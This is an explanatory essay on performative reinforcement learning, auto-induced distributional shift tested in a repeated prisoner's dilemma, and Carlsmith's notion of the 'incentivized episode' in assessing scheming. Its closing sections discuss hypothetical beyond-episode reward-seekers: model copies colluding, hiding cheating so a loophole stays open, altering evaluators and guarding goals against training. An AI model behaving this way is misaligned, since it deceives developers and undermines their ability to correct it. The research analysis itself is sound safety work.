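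Policy-gradient methods that ignore the environment's response do not always reach even a stable policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A policy is *locally stable* if its ordinary gradient, which is the within-episode term computed with the environment held fixed, offers no improvement. It is *globally stable* if no other policy would do better in that fixed environment. The gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so a locally stable policy can still miss better actions in states it never reaches.

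Mandal extends both conditions to random mixtures of policies, with one policy drawn for each episode. Local stability is then attainable however abruptly the environment reacts. Global stability is not always attainable, and Mandal gives an example in which every mixture misses it by at least a fixed amount. The two conditions are the same in the one-step dilemma.

### The dilemma as a test of learning algorithms

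Krueger and colleagues used the dilemma to test which algorithms respond to the cross-episode term. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own behaviour. When a crash-prediction system trained in summer encounters snowy roads in winter, the shift is not auto-induced, because the system did not cause the snow. If its warnings help drivers avoid crashes, the resulting change in the data is auto-induced and desirable. In the dilemma, the shift is the change in start states, and an algorithm fails the test if it learns to cooperate.

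In every version of the test except the one with Q-learning, the learner uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0.

| Learning procedure | What it learned |
|---|---|
| **REINFORCE alone** | To defect, with almost no exceptions |
| **REINFORCE with population-based training** | Often to cooperate, even with selection after every step |
| **REINFORCE with an outer REINFORCE loop** | Some cooperation, but only with intervals longer than one step |
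| **Q-learning with discount 0** | To cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time in 3 of 5 runs |

*Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners only by their reward in the last step of the interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more cooperation with larger populations and shorter intervals.

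A single reward is enough for this selection because a learner's previous action came from nearly the same parameters as its present one. Suppose half the population cooperates 90 percent of the time, earning −0.05 on average, and the other half cooperates 10 percent of the time, earning −0.45. The highest reward, 1/2, goes to learners that cooperated and then defected, which both types do equally often. The next highest, 0, goes to learners that cooperated twice, and nearly all of these are frequent cooperators. Frequent cooperators make up about 77 percent of the best fifth and 23 percent of the worst fifth. One round of copying raises their share of the population from 50 to about 61 percent.

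Defectors can still gain briefly. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defection. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces one of them with a copy of it. The new defector also earns 1/2 at first, because its copy of the environment still reflects an earlier cooperation. After that, both defectors earn −1/2, and selection next copies cooperators.

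This kind of selection estimates the total gradient, much as Chen and Huang's method is designed to do. In the dilemma, it works against the inner REINFORCE updates, which keep pushing towards defection. Cooperation fell to near the level of REINFORCE alone when Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited starting states that another had produced.

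### A longer span and a correlation

Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms for the effect of population-based training. It may optimize over a longer span than the inner learner, or it may pick up the correlation between a learner's current policy and the state that policy has produced. When T = 1, population-based training does not optimize over a longer span, so the correlation must explain the cooperation. To test the mechanisms separately, they ran two other algorithms, each with only one mechanism.

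An outer REINFORCE loop has the longer span. It adjusts the learner's parameters to raise the sum of the last T rewards. With the first start held fixed, the expected sum has a gradient of

−T/2 + (T − 1) = T/2 − 1

since each of the T actions costs 1/2 but only the first T − 1 improve a later reward within the sum. The gradient is −1/2 for T = 1, zero for T = 2 and +4 for T = 10. This agrees with their finding that cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. It also suggests that T = 2 would not be enough, particularly as the inner loop favours defection throughout.

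Q-learning has the correlation but not the longer span. It keeps an estimated value for each action, which with a discount of 0 is the average reward the agent has received for that action. The agent takes the *greedy* action, the one with the higher estimate, in nine-tenths of the steps and picks at random in the rest.

While the greedy action stays the same, successive actions are independent, and defecting earns 1/2 more on average. Over a whole run, successive actions are correlated because the greedy action changes. Suppose cooperation has been greedy for half of a run and defection for the other half, in long stretches. Then 90.5 percent of cooperations followed a cooperation, but only 9.5 percent of defections did. The average reward for cooperation therefore includes 0.81 more inherited reward than the average for defection, which is more than the 1/2 that cooperating gives up.

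This advantage shrinks as cooperation comes to make up most of the record. If we ignore the steps right after a switch, the two averages are equal when the agent has cooperated about 89 percent of the time. Beyond that point, defection has the higher average, so the agent switches to it. Its defections soon lower its rewards, and it switches back. Krueger and colleagues' cooperating agents had reached this kind of balance, with both estimates near −0.07. When the two averages are equal, each equals the overall average reward, (p − 1)/2, where p is the share of steps in which the agent cooperates. An average of −0.07 therefore corresponds to cooperation in 86 percent of steps.

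Q-learning failed the test only under special conditions. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −1/2, and set the first state to "cooperate". With this start, 10 of 30 agents, including the three in the table, cooperated most of the time, and the cooperation persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. The other 20 learned to defect, as did every agent without a start of this kind. The table's three out of five therefore overstates how often the effect occurs, even under conditions chosen to produce it.

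### Prediction tasks and later tests

Krueger and colleagues built a second small test for supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's squared error but removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. Ordinary training kept both predictions near 0, while population-based training with large populations often pushed the second one above 0.5.

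In a simulated news recommender, population-based training with 20 learners raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above about 60 percent, and rotating the learners did not reduce it.

These results all date from 2020 and come from toy learners. They show that the two mechanisms can operate, but reveal little about how strong either would be in a large model, where selection between training runs is far rarer than gradient updates. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later proposal from one of the same researchers, suggests giving the dilemma to language models but reports no results.

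The proposal includes two versions of the test. One describes the goal in a prompt, which makes a failure hard to interpret because the answer may depend on the wording. The other fine-tunes the model in the dilemma with a discount of 0. Under the proposal, cooperation in this second version would be fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model. But a model might also cooperate because it imitates far-sighted people in its training data, or it might recognize the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in that data too.

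## Defining the episode by what training responds to

In the repeated dilemma, agents trained with REINFORCE alone learned to defect, while those trained with REINFORCE and population-based training often learned to cooperate. Every episode was one step long in both cases, so the label "episode" did not determine how far ahead training gave agents an incentive to look. Carlsmith therefore separates two meanings of "episode".

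The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming stretch of time, ending with a reward, that someone has decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a user's conversation with a chatbot. The *incentivized episode* starts when the model acts and covers the period that training penalizes the model for failing to optimize. Training is supposed to put no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after that period.

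The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode often coincide, because people tend to choose units that end with a reward, start from a reset, or have no obvious effect on one another. But a unit can have some of these properties without the others. In the dilemma, each step ends with a reward and strongly affects the next step, and there is no reset, so whether the intuitive episode is also the incentivized episode depends on the learning procedure.

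Carlsmith illustrates an upper bound on the length of the incentivized episode with a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. No update in that run can respond to anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. The bound is shorter for later actions, such as one month for an action on 1 June. The incentivized episode can be much shorter than the time left in training.

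### Causal and predicted consequences

Carlsmith requires the gradients to be *causally* sensitive to the consequences in question. Suppose a model's action at time 1 gets it some gold coins at time 5, and an update at time 6 depends on how many coins it got. The incentivized episode then extends to time 5. Suppose instead that a supervisor predicts at time 2 how many coins the action will bring, and an update at time 3 uses this prediction. Carlsmith does not count this as sensitivity to the coins, even though a perfect prediction would lead to the same update.

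In the dilemma, adding the next episode's reward to a learner's return pushes the learner towards cooperation as much as a MONA-style approval of 1 for cooperating does. But the incentivized episode is two steps long with the added reward and one step long with the approval.

Developers can therefore train a model to pursue long-term results even when the incentivized episode is short. For example, a company might reward a model each day for decisions that look good for long-term profit. If the company's judgments are accurate enough, the best way for the model to earn the daily reward may be to actually pursue long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that it is natural to describe this training as direct pressure towards the long-term goal, but still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because it extends past the period to which the gradients are causally sensitive. Carlsmith expects a precise definition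 to be tricky and leaves it to others.

### A test for one action and one outcome

A first attempt at defining the incentivized episode uses the causal graph. For an action at time t, the episode would run from t to the last outcome that the action can affect and that has a directed path into an update of the policy that produced the action.

Defining the episode by every causal path from an action includes too much, because every action can affect later episodes through the learner's parameters. Every chess game until the end of training would count as part of the same episode, even though the board resets each time. The paths therefore give only the upper bound on the episode.

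A better criterion is whether the outcome's dependence on the action changes the average update. One can test this by computing the average twice with the same parameters, first with the environment working as usual. In the second calculation, the state that links the action to the outcome is drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies but independently of the action and the policy. If the two averages differ, the outcome belongs to the incentivized episode.

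The table applies this test to the next episode's reward in the dilemma, for an agent that cooperates half the time. The numbers for REINFORCE are the average push towards cooperation. The row for population-based selection uses the earlier population, in which half the agents cooperate frequently, and shows how one round of selection changes the share of frequent cooperators.

| Learning procedure | State copies the last action | A fair coin sets the state |
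|---|---|---|
| **REINFORCE alone** | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **REINFORCE with the next reward added** | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| **REINFORCE with approval for cooperating** | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| **Population-based selection** | From 50 to 61 percent | From 50 to 34 percent |

The incentivized episode includes the next reward if the learner adds that reward to the return or if selection acts on a population. It excludes the next reward under REINFORCE alone and under REINFORCE with approval. Excluding it in the approval case matches how Carlsmith wanted to treat predictions.

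The test's result can change during training because it depends on the current parameters and, for some algorithms, the learner's past experience. Q-learning, for example, learned to cooperate in the dilemma only after a specially chosen start.

### Language models and selection between runs

Language models first learn by predicting text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a transformer, the usual architecture of such models, training can shape the computation behind one prediction to improve later ones, so Carlsmith warns against treating each prediction as a separate episode. At each position in the text, a transformer computes internal values that its computations at later positions can use. Training adds up the errors over the whole text, so the gradient of a late error also changes the early computations that contributed to it.

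Suppose the computation at one position can either reduce the error there by 0.2, or store a fact that reduces the error at each of three later positions by 0.1. Storing the fact reduces the total error by 0.3, so training favours it. If gradients could not pass between positions, training would favour the immediate reduction of 0.2.

In training on existing text, the model sees the true next token whatever it predicted, so it cannot make the rest of the text easier to predict by changing its prediction. The incentivized episode is therefore one token long if the action is the prediction, but it can last until the end of the text if the action is the internal computation. When developers train a model on answers it writes itself, its choice of token does affect later predictions, because each token it chooses becomes part of what it reads next.

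Selection between training runs can also lengthen the incentivized episode. In an example that Carlsmith calls unrealistic, developers train 1,000 agents to play the strategy game StarCraft, update each one over 100 games, and keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection would favour an agent that gave up reward in earlier games to do better in the last one, if such a trade were possible. The updates within each game might discourage this trade, as REINFORCE does in the dilemma.

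Researchers also try out learning algorithms and keep those that work best, and models whose tendencies help them spread may become more common. If every such process counted, the incentivized episode could extend well beyond a single training run. Carlsmith thinks these pressures are generally weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is. This makes sense, but the length of the incentivized episode then depends on how strong one decides a pressure must be to count. It would be more informative to state how strongly each process responds to consequences at each distance in time.

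### Which learning algorithms are episodic

Dai (2019) began an earlier discussion of this problem in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An *oracle* here is an AI that only answers questions. In randomly chosen episodes, nobody reads the oracle's answer. A program compares the answer with a correct one obtained independently and uses the difference to train the oracle. Dai wanted an oracle that tries to do well only in the current episode, but noted that training might not produce one.

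A commenter called Ofer described a learning algorithm that evaluates one episode at a time and still favours policies that help later episodes. The algorithm replaces all the model's parameters with random ones if the model fails to achieve the episode's goal, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Eventually, one should expect a model that succeeds in every later episode, if such a model exists.

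In the dilemma, let success mean a reward of at least 0, and let the random draw choose between always cooperating and always defecting. A defector can succeed once, after a cooperation, but fails in the next episode. A cooperator that starts after a cooperation gets 0 every time, so the algorithm never replaces it. If the first state is "defect", the algorithm settles on always cooperating after six episodes on average, although it never adds up reward across episodes.

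Dai replied that gradient descent should behave differently, because the gradient for one episode leads away from parameters that do worse in that episode to do better in later ones. Ofer agreed but said the original argument still seemed to apply to evolutionary algorithms. In November 2019, Ofer added that it did not seem to apply to common practical algorithms.

Dai then asked how one could recognize an episodic algorithm without running or simulating it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm makes policies with a given property more likely. Ofer's algorithm clearly favors policies whose actions lead to high rewards in future episodes, since only those policies last. Christiano added that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing reward per episode, with the starting conditions taken as given.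 The later Q-learning results in the dilemma show that a discount of 0 does not always guarantee this.

### What training rewards and what a model wants

The incentivized episode limits which consequences can shape the updates, but the resulting model may care about other consequences. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might come to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time. If both goals earn the same reward, the reward favors neither, but training might still produce the longer-term goal because it is simpler to represent. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people try to influence events that far ahead.

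Evan Hubinger, commenting on Dai's post, made a similar distinction. If developers use population-based training and get a model that optimizes across episodes, training rewarded that behavior. If they get such a model from standard training, it may be because far-sighted agents are simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted that gradient descent would stop at such a model, because some of its parameters presumably control how far ahead it plans, and training should keep adjusting them until the model optimizes only within the current episode. Hubinger replied that an agent may learn to discount rewards from one step to the next and continue doing so past the episode boundary.

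Dai's argument requires training to include situations where looking further ahead reduces reward in the current episode. Without them, gradient updates would favor a shorter horizon for the model only insofar as long-range planning wastes computation.

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time, but a model may learn to finish a task within a certain number of simulated steps, clicks or tokens. The same number of steps can take longer if a user waits a week between two messages or developers pause a simulation. A goal limited to 100 clicks could therefore extend past the end of the incentivized episode, even if it never did so in training.

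### An objection to the definition

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's section calls the concept of an incentivized episode confused. The reader argues that the definition alone cannot establish that training doesn't push a model to care about consequences after some point, unless that point is the end of training. On this view, "incentivizing episode" would be a better name, because the definition picks out the events that cause the updates, and those updates could encourage the model to care about more than the episode.

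In the reader's main example, developers have excellent tools for reading a model's internal activity and reward the patterns that make up caring about the distant future. The reward arrives immediately, and no distant consequence affects the gradients. The reader argues that it would still be misleading to say this training does not directly push the model towards long-term goals. The reader admits that the example is contrived, but thinks that less obvious versions may occur without anyone noticing.

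One reader argues that an update changes how the model behaves after the episode just as directly as it changes behaviour within it, so calling some effects "direct" does not help. The later effects are only harder to predict. The important factor is how reliably the earlier and later effects occur together. Someone who keeps a number x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they adjust. Likewise, training can favour a long-term goal even if good performance within the episode does not require one, as long as models that perform well are more likely to have such a goal.

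The objection applies most clearly where Carlsmith considers why long-term goals might not arise naturally. One reason he gives is that the gradients, by definition, do not directly pressure the model to have such goals. The company that rewards its model for pursuing long-term profit is a counterexample. Carlsmith discusses that case earlier but does not make an exception for it in this passage.

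The objection doesn't affect Carlsmith's other reason, which is that training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward in the current episode. For example, a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem gets a lower reward if it spends them writing a letter to ask future mathematicians to solve it. The penalty depends on how the learning rule assigns reward, so changing the definition of an episode doesn't change it.

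An incentivized episode can sometimes be shown to be shorter than the whole of training, so the reader's first point is also too strong if it denies this. With REINFORCE in the dilemma, for example, one can calculate that the average update does not respond to the next reward. Anyone trying to establish the length of an incentivized episode would have to do it this way, for a particular algorithm in a particular environment. Carlsmith likewise warns against assuming that this length is known, and recommends examining the details of training and running experiments.

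A formal definition can identify which consequences affect an update, given the algorithm, the environment and the current parameters. Different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the definition cannot identify which goals the updates strengthen.

The reader accepts that the practical difference may be small if it only changes Carlsmith's view from "impossible by definition" to "rare". The reader's comment was the only one under the post, and Carlsmith had not replied there by September 2025.

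### Reward in this episode or in later ones

Two goals with different horizons may differ only slightly, as in AIs that want reward for its own sake. An *on-episode reward-seeker* wants only the reward that will reinforce its current actions. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* wants reward for some larger version of itself, such as all copies of a model that share the same weights.

The beyond-episode kind is probably more dangerous. Its copies have a reason to work together and, like a schemer, to hide bad behaviour so that developers keep using them.

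A model may already lean towards the broader goal when reinforcement learning begins. The texts it learned from usually refer to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers may train it to have a consistent character. Whether reinforcement learning then removes the broader goal depends partly on whether the training episodes affect one another.

Suppose a model can cheat on a task, and in a separate episode earns reward for reporting honestly what it did. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole, but it would then get a lower reward for its report. Or suppose several copies of a model each write part of a program and get reward only for their own part. A copy that spends time helping the others gets less done on its own part. A model that tries to alter the evaluator to benefit later episodes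 also wastes effort, and may be penalized if a monitor notices.

In the repeated dilemma, an agent that cares about reward in later episodes cooperates, and REINFORCE pushes it towards defection. If a coin flip sets the state before each episode, the same agent defects, as does an agent that cares only about the current episode, so training has no difference in behaviour to act on. Full resets remove the opportunity to influence later episodes but can leave the motive in place.

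Developers could create such opportunities on purpose. Carlsmith suggests offering a model the chance to give up gold coins in this episode for more coins later, and training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might protect its long-term goal by refusing the offer, a behavior called *goal-guarding*. It would then behave like an on-episode reward-seeker for as long as it believed training continued.

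A beyond-episode reward-seeker may be bad at goal-guarding for two reasons. It has many chances during training to gain reward for other copies, so it is more tempted to pursue its goal there than a model that wants to make paperclips and has no realistic way to do so. Its goal also differs from the on-episode goal only in scope, so a small change to the parameters might be enough to turn the first into the second. However, both kinds of reward-seeker already have to understand how developers evaluate them, and that knowledge helps with goal-guarding. The developers' safety tests may also favour models that guard their goals well.

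A published estimate from 2026 for near-future models gives 55 percent to on-episode reward-seekers, 25 percent to beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goals, and 20 percent to beyond-episode reward-seekers that do not. These figures are tentative judgements, not measurements, and they leave aside how likely a model is to be a reward-seeker at all. The authors favour the on-episode kind because they expect that near-future models will not be good at goal-guarding, that their sense of self will be easy to change, and that some of their training episodes will interact. Training seemed to involve little such interaction at the time, but the authors expected more as developers began to train several copies of a model together.
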